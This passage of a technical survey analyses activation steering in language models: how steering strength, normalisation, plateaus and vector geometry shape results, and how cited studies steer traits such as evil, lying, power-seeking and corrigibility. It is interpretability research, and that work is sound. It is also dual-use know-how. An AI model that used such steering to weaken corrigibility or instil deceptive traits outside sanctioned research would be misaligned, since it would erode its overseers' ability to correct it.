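where d is the number of dimensions and |h| is the length of h. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. If we add αv at some layer, the final activation is

h + αv + R(α)

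where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each of those layers works from a normalised input, so its contribution stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. Eventually αv is much longer than the other two terms together. Normalisation then divides by a length close to α|v|, which makes h and R(α) negligible, and the logits approach W norm(v). Since h has dropped out, the model gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt. Pushing in the opposite direction leads to the corresponding limit for −v.

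Suppose an activation has length 10 and v is a unit vector at right angles to it. If we ignore R(α), the cosine between the steered activation and v is α/√(100 + α²).

| α | Cosine with v | Cosine with the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The prompt's influence fades gradually rather than disappearing at a particular strength. The first unit of push raises the cosine with v by 0.10, while going from 50 to 100 adds only about 0.01. In a real network R(α) also matters, so v may need to be long compared with everything the later layers add, as well as with the activation at the steered layer.

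The argument does not depend on v standing for a concept. A random vector would also lead to output that does not depend on the prompt. So an effect that levels off at high α does not show that the model is expressing the concept as fully as it can. The limit does show which words v points to most strongly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list words that were among the ten most probable next tokens at α = 200. For "evil", these include "horrifying", "terror" and "murderous". For "lying", they include "absurd" and "thieves", but also "truth" and "spiritual".

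### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. The twelve concepts included evil, joy, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. The negative set was either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 that the model under test generated from an empty prompt. In most experiments the team added the vector at every position of the prompt.

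The team tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most rose, peaked and fell, and a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts. Because these tokens were chosen for their high probability under strong steering, they are not a fair sample of the vocabulary. The real models also matched the predicted mechanism less well than the predicted shapes. In the simple model, the tokens with the highest M become the most probable at high strength. In the real models, this was true when the team steered the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers.

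To measure concept probability, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength α and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. The curves of probability against α were mostly sigmoidal, and in the appendix they describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Sometimes a punctuation mark such as a hyphen or full stop became the most probable token over a range of α, and the text degenerated. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the curves were less clean for lying than for joy.

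The judge used for these curves gave a positive verdict for any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so a model that only repeated "terror" would count as expressing evil. For evil in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose early, dipped and then rose again. The team traced the early rise to words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly accepted. A stricter prompt, with examples of what should not count, removed most of that rise. The sigmoid is therefore good evidence that the output keeps moving towards the concept's vocabulary, but weaker evidence that the direction keeps its meaning.

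The predictions about cross-entropy held up better. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed a U shape around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large strengths in both directions, as normalisation implies. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, also fell as the strength of the "evil" vector increased. The patterns for tokens and concepts persisted when v was computed from only ten texts on each side.

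### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step rule from these results. The first step is to find α⋆, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, for example by giving nearly all the probability to a few tokens or producing output that no longer depends on the prompt. The second is to search between 0 and α⋆ for the strength that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

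They present this rule as a way to narrow the search, which still has to be run. Raj chose his settings in a similar way, and most of them exceeded the permitted loss on fresh questions. It would be safer to check the budget on prompts not used to choose α, especially since the theory predicts that the best strength varies from prompt to prompt. The rule also doesn't check meaning. In the nine-letter example, α = 1 reproduces the lowercase distribution exactly, but a search that counted only lowercase letters would select α = 2 instead unless the quality budget ruled it out.

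### The off-manifold account

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation of why strong steering fails. They assume that activations from inputs the model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the activation manifold, and that the later layers become less able to process an activation as it moves away from this surface. They call this ability validity, and they assume that losing it causes most of the damage from steering.

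Their measurements use pairs of answers to the same question, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. The preference log-odds are the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the sum of the two probabilities, also converted to log-odds. It is meant to capture whether the model can still produce a coherent, relevant answer, but it is a narrow measure, because a model that switched to a third, equally good answer would also lose utility.

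The experiments used Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with data on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark. Preference rose in a nearly straight line for small pushes, then curved and levelled off. Utility was usually highest near zero, declined on both sides and then stabilised. Changing the model's weights and scaling that change up or down produced the same pattern, so it is not limited to added vectors.

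To describe these curves, they let validity depend on strength as follows:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

preference log-odds = (sα + c) × D(α) + b

utility log-odds = u × D(α) + b′

Here α₀ is the strength at which the activation comes closest to the manifold, L sets how far one can push the activation before validity falls, and p sets how steeply it falls. The utility formula has no term that grows with α because the formula rests on the assumption that the steering direction does not affect utility directly.

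The remaining parameters are all fitted to the data. Since α₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative pushes, a preference curve has nine adjustable numbers. With that freedom, the curves fit very well. For difference-of-means vectors, R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the fitted curve accounts for, was between 0.95 and 0.99. But none of these fits uses a measurement of how far an activation is from the manifold. The formula also allows very different outcomes at high strength. Preference eventually falls back to b if p is above ½, levels off if p is exactly ½, and keeps growing if p is below ½.

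Xu and colleagues also designed SPLIT, a training method for steering vectors that aims to raise preference while protecting utility. On AxBench with Gemma, its vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for the difference of means. The result is useful in practice but does not test the manifold assumption, because SPLIT trains on the probabilities of the two answers and does not use distance from the manifold.

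### Whether the two accounts can be told apart

Normalisation alone can produce the curve that Xu and colleagues attribute to declining validity. Suppose that we steer the final activation with a unit vector v and measure the log-odds between two next tokens. These log-odds are linear in the normalised activation, so for some vector w they are proportional to w · (h + αv) / |h + αv|. Let h∥ be the component of h along v, and h⊥ the length of the rest of h. Then |h + αv|² = h⊥² + (α + h∥)², and therefore

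log-odds ∝ (w · h + α(w · v)) × (1 + (α + h∥)²/h⊥²)^(−½)

This is the preference formula above, with α₀ = −h∥, L = h⊥² and p = ½. For the activation of length 10 at right angles to v, α₀ = 0 and L = 100. The decay model would fit perfectly in this case even if the network's later computation never became less valid, so a high R² is not evidence for one account over the other.

The accounts make different predictions about the fitted numbers. If only normalisation is at work, p is ½ for both positive and negative pushes, and L depends on the activation's length and its angle to v. In the off-manifold account, L should be larger for directions that run along the manifold than for directions that cut across it, even when the activation's length and its angle to the direction are the same. Researchers could test this by comparing such directions. The normalisation prediction holds cleanly only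 for the final activation, because at earlier layers R(α) also changes with the push.

The accounts are also compatible. Normalisation is part of the architecture, so it certainly limits the effect of large pushes. It is still unclear how much of the damage at moderate strengths occurs because later layers process unfamiliar activations badly.

There is some evidence that the cross-entropy theorem does not extend to every measure of performance when the push is small. Xu and colleagues found that a slight push sometimes increased utility, and they suggest that utility may not be highest exactly at the unsteered activation. Their formula allows for this by letting α₀ differ from zero. This result does not contradict the theorem, which concerns average loss on the training data of a perfectly trained model.

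### Different vectors with the same local effect

So far v has been given, but several vectors can have almost the same effect on behaviour. Applied to all the logits at once, the linear approximation for small pushes becomes

f(h + αv) − f(h) ≈ αJv

where each row of the matrix J, the Jacobian, is the gradient of one logit. The null space of J consists of the vectors n for which Jn = 0. Adding such an n to v does not change the first-order effect, because J(v + n) = Jv. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that infinitely many vectors steer equally well, so behaviour alone cannot show which of them represents the concept.

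Their proof applies only where the linear approximation holds, and J differs from one activation to another. Final normalisation is a simple example of what can happen where the approximation fails. It discards length, so lengthening the final activation h without changing its direction doesn't affect the logits. A unit vector n along h is therefore in the null space of J at h. Using the earlier activation of length 10, with v at right angles to it, we can compare pushing along v with pushing along v + n.

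| α | Cosine with v after adding αv | Cosine with v after adding α(v + n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The vectors v and v + n have the same effect at first, but their effects differ as the push grows. The logits also approach different limits, because the limit depends on the whole added vector. On another prompt, the final activation points in a different direction, so adding n turns it rather than only lengthening it, and v and v + n can differ even for very small pushes. They agree at every strength and on every prompt only if n has no effect anywhere the activation can go. This happens in the simple model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where J is the same matrix W for every context, but nothing guarantees it in a transformer.

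Venkatesh and Kurapath tested equivalence on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random unit vectors at right angles to v and used classifiers to score the steered text. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible, and stayed close up to α = 3. They report mostly small differences on prompts with new topics and genres, but on the original kind of prompt the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

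But a vector at right angles to v need not be in the null space, and the paper's logit measurements suggest that these vectors were not. In that test, the added vector was as long as v. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by 43.7, and adding the second vector moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113 and 118. To first order, a vector in the null space would hardly have moved the logits. The classifiers may have missed changes that were clear in the logits.

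Their estimate of the size of the null space has a similar problem. They found that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and they treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But activations from 200 prompts could not have varied along more than 199 dimensions. More importantly, a direction along which activations rarely vary may still affect the output. If Xu and colleagues are right, pushing in such a direction takes the activation off the manifold and should do particular harm. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones the network ignores.

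Despite these problems, it is still mathematically true that if a small push on one prompt has the intended effect, many other vectors would have had the same effect. This ambiguity is worst on an activation plateau, a region where small pushes in any direction barely change the output. Pushes too large for the linear approximation to hold can distinguish vectors that look the same at low strength, and so can new prompts. Researchers would still need other evidence to decide which of the vectors, if any, represents the concept.

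## Experiments that vary the size of the push

Theory gives reasons to expect a strong push to stop working like a weak one, but not the strength at which this will happen in a given network. Researchers look for this point by increasing the push in steps and recording what changes. One of the clearest early experiments used an image generator instead of a language model, so the researchers knew the exact distribution of the vectors they were moving.

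### Faces edited beyond the data

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a latent code (a vector of random numbers) into a realistic image. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, studied GANs that generate faces from codes with 512 entries, each drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. They scored the generated faces for five attributes. For each attribute, they trained a linear support vector machine to find the hyperplane, or flat boundary, that best separated the codes of faces with the attribute from those of faces without it. The unit vector n perpendicular to this boundary serves as a concept direction, and adding a multiple of it, αn, to a code edits the face.

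They tested each boundary on 6,000 faces with clear attribute scores and on 480,000 random faces, which included ambiguous ones.

| Attribute | Accuracy on clear examples | Accuracy on all random faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

Moderate edits worked well. Heads turned gradually, even though the classifier was trained on only two categories of pose, and the GAN produced profile views and eyeglasses that were scarce in its training images. But when the team kept moving the code in the same direction, the whole appearance of the face changed. In their example, which edited gender, the face no longer looked like the same person once the code was more than about 5 units from the boundary.

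Five units from the boundary is far outside the data. A code's distance from the boundary is its projection n · z, which follows a standard normal distribution when the code is Gaussian and n is a unit vector. Fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units away, counting both sides. Among 480,000 random codes, the expected number is about 0.3, so the accuracies in the table provide essentially no evidence about that region. The problem can't be detected from the code's length either, because moving a typical code 5 units from the boundary increases its length only from about 22.6 to about 23.2, which is still ordinary.

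Shen and colleagues argue that this effect does not undermine their understanding of the latent space, because ordinary sampling would almost never produce such codes. This is a fair defence of the direction as a description of the faces the GAN normally generates, but it is less helpful for editing faces, because an edit can put a code anywhere. The extreme images also still showed the attribute clearly, so a test that checked only for the attribute would have counted them as successes.

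The paper does offer a remedy for a related problem: editing one attribute can change another. Older people wear glasses more often, so an edit of age may add glasses. If n₁ is the direction for age and n₂ the direction for glasses, the team moves the code along n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂ rather than n₁, which leaves the code's projection onto n₂ unchanged. This protects only attributes for which someone has fitted a direction, and personal identity was not one of the five.

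### Small pushes that do almost nothing

Nobody knows the distribution of a language model's activations in this way, but researchers can measure how the output changes as they move an activation away from the value the input produced. Ordinary activations often lie on activation plateaus, also called stable regions, where small disturbances change the output little. *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* (Janiak et al., 2024) describes these regions and is one of several studies from that period to find them.

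Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far one has to push to leave the plateau. To separate the effect of direction from that of length, they rotated each activation h towards a direction d while keeping its length fixed:

h(θ) = cos θ × h + sin θ × |h| × d⊥

Here θ is the angle of rotation, and d⊥ is a unit vector along the part of d perpendicular to h. They rotated the activation at layer 2, ran the rest of the network, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They took the median over 30 snippets of web text, each five tokens long. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this response crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response they could get from the less effective one, so the response has already started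 to grow before the rotation reaches this angle.

Plateaus can stop a push's effect from being proportional to its strength, even when the push is small. The approximation S(α) ≈ α(v · ∇f(h)) still holds for a small enough push, but the slope on a plateau is close to zero and is a poor guide to the effect beyond the edge. Doubling the strength adds almost nothing if the stronger push stays on the plateau, but it can much more than double the effect if that push crosses the edge. Proportionality can also fail for large pushes, where the sigmoid curve and normalisation flatten the response. Someone who tests only weak pushes might wrongly conclude that a direction has no effect.

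It is hard to tell whether this conflicts with the results of Xu and colleagues, who found that preference between two answers rose in a nearly straight line for small pushes. They measured the log-odds of two chosen answers, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed a very early layer and measured the total movement of a late activation. A push that counts as small in one experiment may also be large in the other. A better comparison would repeat both measurements on the same pushes.

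### Whether concept directions get special treatment

The main purpose of the 2026 experiment was to test an idea about why plateaus exist. Many researchers believe that networks use superposition, meaning they represent more features than they have dimensions. Feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature creates a little interference along the others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress this interference without suppressing the features themselves. If networks do this, they should respond more strongly to a push along a single feature direction than to an equal push along a mixture of two.

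To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made two directions perpendicular, mixed them in varying proportions and found the plateau-breaking angle θ for each mixture. With θ₁ and θ₂ as the angles for the pure directions, and φ as the mixing angle, they fitted the equation

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the boundary of the plateau is an ellipse and the pure directions have no advantage over their mixtures. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger push to reach that boundary. The exponent describes how directions differ, not how fast the response grows as the push gets stronger.

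Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions, which are differences of means between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered concepts such as gender, wealth and sentiment, along with natural and programming languages, and gave 318 pairs with little overlap. Other candidates came from sparse autoencoders and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large downstream effect. They compared these with random directions, principal components (the directions in which ordinary activations vary most) and averaged differences between randomly paired activations.

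| Type of direction, Gemma-2-9B | Median p | Mean p, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |

Random differences are the most informative comparison because they come from real activations in the same way as contrastive directions and lack only the shared concept. The result for contrastive directions held in six models from different families. It also held when the researchers added a vector instead of rotating, intervened at layers 5, 10 or 20, or measured the response differently. Across these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually turned contrastive directions into random ones,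 the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The difference is consistent but small. If two directions break the plateau at the same angle, then with p = 2.3 an even mixture of them breaks it at an angle whose sine is only about 5% larger. If each direction had a completely independent threshold, the sine would be 41% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that 2.3 is probably an underestimate, because their directions only approximate the model's real features. In a small artificial network with known features, they found exponents of 3 to 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. They put little weight on the exact values, because this network differs greatly from a language model.

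An exponent above 2 could also arise in a network with a perfectly linear response if the downstream effects of the two pushes partly cancelled, which would make the boundary a tilted ellipse. A cosine of −0.09 between those effects would be enough to require the extra 5%. However, there is no obvious reason why most contrastive pairs should cancel in this way, and random differences show no such tendency. Mixing one direction with the reverse of the other would test this explanation. If it is right, the effects would then reinforce each other and the exponent would fall below 2, whereas it would stay above 2 if the result is specific to feature directions.

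Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might arise without error correction, either because training simply makes networks robust or because later layers return a slightly displaced activation to the manifold of ordinary ones. A preliminary search for directions with a high exponent found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent is not enough to show that a direction represents a concept.

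Differences in sensitivity between directions may matter more than the exponent when choosing a steering strength. By one measure of the effect on next-word predictions, the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. A rotation large enough to leave the plateau along one direction may therefore be far too small to do so along another, even in the same layer.

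### Angle and length

Ordinary steering adds a vector, which changes both the angle and the length of an activation. If v is a unit vector, r is the original length of the activation and c is its original cosine with v, then

new length = √(r² + 2rcα + α²)

new cosine with v = (rc + α) / new length

The same α can therefore have very different effects on different tokens. Here are four activations after a push of α = 10:

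| Original length | Original cosine | New cosine | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.71 | +41% |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.50 | none |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.87 | +73% |
| 40 | 0 | 0.24 | +3% |

Dividing α by the average activation length, as Raj does, makes strengths easier to compare between models, but it doesn't remove these differences between tokens.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested what an activation's angle and length each contribute. They used seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes trained on activations rescaled to the same length classified about as well as probes trained on the original activations. Probes trained only on the length did little better than guessing. So for these concepts, nearly all the information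 a linear probe can use is in the angle.

Activation length still affected how well the models worked after steering. In one comparison, the researchers steered every token's activation to the same target cosine with the concept direction v, either by rotating it at constant length or by adding enough v to reach the target. The two methods produce activations that point in the same direction but differ in length. At high targets, rotation raised perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy, so lower is better) on ordinary text much more than addition did, and it lowered scores on MMLU exam questions more.

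They then kept the target cosine at 0.7 and varied the length of the rotated activations. Making the activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while measures of the concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The best length may be greater, since 20% was the largest increase they tried and it gave the lowest perplexity every time at that target.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length can hold less other information. The geometry supports part of this. If an activation starts at right angles to v, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 with v shrinks the rest of it to 71% of its original size. Adding v until the activation reaches the same cosine leaves the rest intact but makes the activation 40% longer.

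Normalisation complicates this explanation. The next layer rescales both versions to the same length, so its input is the same. The extra length matters only when that layer adds its output to the residual stream, because the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. A longer activation may therefore help by limiting the influence of later layers that respond badly to it. This would fit the off-manifold account, but the experiments do not distinguish it from the explanation based on room for other information.

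Length mattered less when the researchers added the same αv to every token. Restoring the original lengths afterwards, without changing the directions, made little difference. This may be because adding a fixed vector hardly turns a very long activation, while steering to a fixed target cosine turns it as far as any other. The benefit of extra length may therefore depend on how strongly the method steers the tokens that are hardest to turn. All these tests intervened at a single layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

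Reports of steering results would be more informative if they gave the angle and length that the push produces, and how much both vary between tokens, instead of α alone.

### Concept presence against usefulness

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods by whether the steered text expresses the concept and still answers the question, which angles and perplexities do not show. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the model answered ten general instructions at 14 steering strengths. A language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them gives a zero overall.

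They set α by multiplying a steering factor by the largest scores along the direction from texts in a separate detection test. A factor of 1 therefore adds roughly as much as the strongest natural example contains.

As the factor increased, relevance to the instruction fell steadily for every method. The presence of the concept rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later ones. The later layers more closely resemble the simple model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues because fewer layers remain to transform the push before it affects the words. A push at an earlier layer passes through more layers, which can turn an unfamiliar activation into text that no longer expresses anything.

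It was hard to find a strength that did well on all three grades. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept using half the instructions and tested it on the other half. The difference-of-means vector scored an average of 0.24 out of 2, compared with 0.89 for prompting the model to include the concept. Linear probes scored only 0.10, although they detected concepts as well as the difference of means did (both had an AUROC of 0.94). Vectors from ReFT-r1, a method that trains one direction for both detection and steering, scored 0.54. They also gave the most concept presence at any given level of relevance, so the trade-off depends on the direction as well as the strength.

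Features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.17, even lower than the difference of means, but this may reflect a poor choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that with better selection and labelling, such features come close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. A low score on a sweep can mean that the vector does not match its label, in which case changing the strength will not help.

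Wu and colleagues also tested clamping, which sets an autoencoder feature to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. Low and high settings had similar effects, both increasing the presence of the concept and reducing relevance. A low setting therefore doesn't guarantee a small intervention, because the size of the shift also depends on how active the feature already was.

The loss of relevance raises the question of what else a push disturbs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change in the activation's projection onto other features. They estimate it as

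(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and Σ now stands for the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. If one simply adds αv, this grows with α², like the rise in cross-entropy for small pushes in the simple model. In Qwen2.5-14B, damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. That is weaker support for this particular formula than it may seem, because any measure that grows with steering strength might show a similar pattern. The formula also assigns the lowest cost to changes along directions in which ordinary activations have little extent, which is the opposite of what the off-manifold account predicts.

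### How the usable strength differs between concepts

AxBench adjusts the strength for each concept but keeps the layer fixed. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched over both, trying 50 combinations in each search. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B towards 20 concepts, including evil, humour, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the score was the average of the two ratings.

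For some concepts, many nearby layers and strengths worked almost equally well, while for others a small change in either setting caused a steep drop in performance. The researchers measured the width of the usable range only indirectly, by counting how many trials a search needed to reach 95% of its best score. The average was 13.7, with a standard deviation of 10.7, so some concepts were much harder to tune than others. If a study uses one standard layer and strength for every concept, a good direction can therefore look bad because the setting doesn't suit it.

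The scores are simple averages, so a fully coherent answer with no trace of the concept scores 50, and so does complete nonsense that the judge rates as full of the concept. AxBench's harmonic mean would give both answers much lower scores. The best score for evil was 79.8 in Gemma 3 27B but only 55.3 in Gemma 2 2B, which may be little better than not steering at all.

Most of the best strengths were larger than the natural difference between examples. Robertson and colleagues built their standard vector by averaging the differences between responses that showed the concept and responses that did not, so a strength of 1 adds that average difference. Wherever this vector gave the best result, the chosen strength was between 1.5 and 4.5. The searches may have favoured the kind of exaggeration that appeared above α = 1 in the nine-letter example, because a judge that gives higher scores for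 strong expression of a concept will favour exaggeration until coherence suffers. The strength of 4.5 was also the highest in the planned search range, so the real optimum in that case could be higher.

The best strength for a concept differed between models. For maritime language, it was 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 in Gemma 3 27B and 4.0 in Llama 3.3 70B. For talk of cryptography, it was 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 respectively. Each strength is a multiple of that model's own average difference, so the numbers already account for differences in vector length.

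The results also depend on which model judges the responses. When the team had three judge models rate the same responses from Gemma 3 27B, the average concept ratings were 59, 48 and 40. All three judges picked the same best combination of layer and strength for only 9 of the 20 concepts, and for 4 concepts each judge picked a different one. They agreed much better on how well the best settings worked, so the uncertainty is mainly about exactly which layer and strength are best.

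To explain why some concepts are harder, Robertson and colleagues examined the individual differences behind each vector, which came from applying five pairs of prompts to 100 questions. They defined granularity as the average cosine between differences from the same question, divided by the average cosine between all differences. A value well above 1 means that different prompt pairs give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction and the choice of prompt for 16%, while the rest depended on the combination of the two.

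Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (correlation −0.46) and to need more trials (correlation 0.37 in the paper's main text, 0.44 in its abstract). Both relationships leave most of the variation unexplained, but they suggest one reason why a stronger push sometimes doesn't help. If the right direction differs between questions, pushing harder along the average direction also adds more of the wrong component to each answer.

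Some vectors have a narrow range of usable strengths because of how researchers built them rather than because of the concept. For hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, coherence collapsed above a strength of about 2.5 with the standard vector. Two of the five prompt pairs pointed in a different direction from the others, and a vector built without them preserved coherence at higher strengths. In Gemma 3 27B, different pairs stood out, and leaving them out made the results slightly worse. A strength limit measured for one vector may therefore not apply to another built from different prompts, even for the same concept and model.

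## Measurements of whether one direction fits the whole activation space

Robertson and colleagues found that the best direction for some concepts changed from one question to the next. For those concepts, a single vector fitted to all the questions is a compromise. Researchers can measure how good a compromise it is by fitting separate directions to different parts of the data and comparing them.

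### Fitting a direction in each region

The method divides the activations into regions, using either a known property of the inputs or a clustering algorithm. It then computes a concept direction within each region and takes the cosine between that direction and the global direction, which is computed from all the data. If one direction fits everywhere, these cosines should be close to 1.

A global direction can fail badly for a concept like "one day later", where each negative example is a day of the week and its positive partner is the next day. Over a whole week, the positive and negative examples are the same seven days, so the global difference of means is zero. But the vector from Monday to Tuesday is not zero, and adding it to Monday's activation gives Tuesday's.

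Low cosines can also be an artefact, for example of small samples. Suppose the difference within a typical pair has a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction and the rest is independent noise. The average difference over 1,000 pairs then has a cosine of about 0.995 with the true direction, but the average over 20 pairs has a cosine of only about 0.82.

Clustering can cause a second artefact, in which the directions measured in different regions disagree even though the concept points the same way everywhere. Suppose every positive example differs from its negative partner by the same vector v, of length 1, plus noise. In one dimension perpendicular to v, the negative examples have noise with variance 1, independent of their partners' noise. If clustering splits the negative examples into those that are high and low in this dimension, the two groups have means of about +0.8 and −0.8 there, while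 their positive partners average zero in both. The regional directions therefore tilt in opposite ways, and each has a cosine of 0.78 with v but only 0.22 with the other. Clustering on the midpoint of each pair avoids this if the noise is Gaussian and equally large in both classes.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied the regional test to corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. They recorded activations at layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B, clustered the negative examples and computed a vector from each cluster to its positive partners. The regional vectors differed substantially from the global one and formed separate clusters. The paper plots the cosines but doesn't state their values.

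Because the team clustered only the negative examples, the second artefact may explain part of this result. The answer format is another possible cause. The data consist of multiple-choice questions in which the corrigible answer is sometimes (A) and sometimes (B). If the activations record the chosen letter, negative examples will cluster by letter, and the regional vectors will include a change from A to B in one cluster and from B to A in the other. This would fit the paper's finding that clusters were clearer for four behaviours tested with multiple-choice questions than for four tones of voice tested with free text. Repeating the analysis separately for each letter would show whether the regional differences remain.

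### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues designed a steering method whose direction changes with position. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after adding products of the activation's entries, such as squares and cubes. A straight line in the new coordinates can correspond to a curve in activation space. If φ converts an activation into 20 such coordinates and ψ approximately converts them back, the steered activation is

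h + ψ(φ(h) + αz) − ψ(φ(h))

where z is the unit vector between the class means in the new coordinates. The same α can therefore move two activations in different directions and by different distances. If φ and ψ are linear, the push is the same for every h, and the method becomes ordinary steering.

They compared it with a straight push in two small models. The scores for the four behaviours are the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, and the scores for the four tones are increases on a judge's 100-point scale.

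| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
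| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

The curved method won ten of the sixteen comparisons, lost five and tied one. Some of its wins were very large, but so was its loss on rudeness in Llama. It also lost on corrigibility in Llama, the case the paper uses to show that the direction differs between regions, so such differences may be real without making curved steering better.

These scores compare each method at its own best strength, so the methods may differ in how far they move the activations and how much coherence they lose. This matters most for Phi, where straight steering hardly changed the multiple-choice answers but raised the tone scores by 61 to 90 points. Stronger straight steering might have changed those answers too.

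The paper's more direct evidence for curvature is also hard to interpret. The team trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates, then divided the shortest distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They take a ratio of 1 to mean that the surface is flat. But the first distance is in activation space and the second is in the compressed space, so a flat surface would give a ratio of 3 if decoding tripled every distance.

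In a simulation on spheres, where the curvature is known, the curved method stayed about three times closer to the data than straight steering when curvature was high. However, the spheres shrank by a factor of 200 as curvature rose, while the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so straight steering moved points very far relative to the sphere's size. The curved method could not overshoot like this because ψ always returned a weighted average of training points in the simulation. Some of its advantage may therefore come from limiting how far points move.

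### A map of a model's numerical beliefs

A curved path is easier to test when the correct output at each point is known. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution, so the team could read the model's "belief" about the mean and standard deviation directly from its output probabilities.

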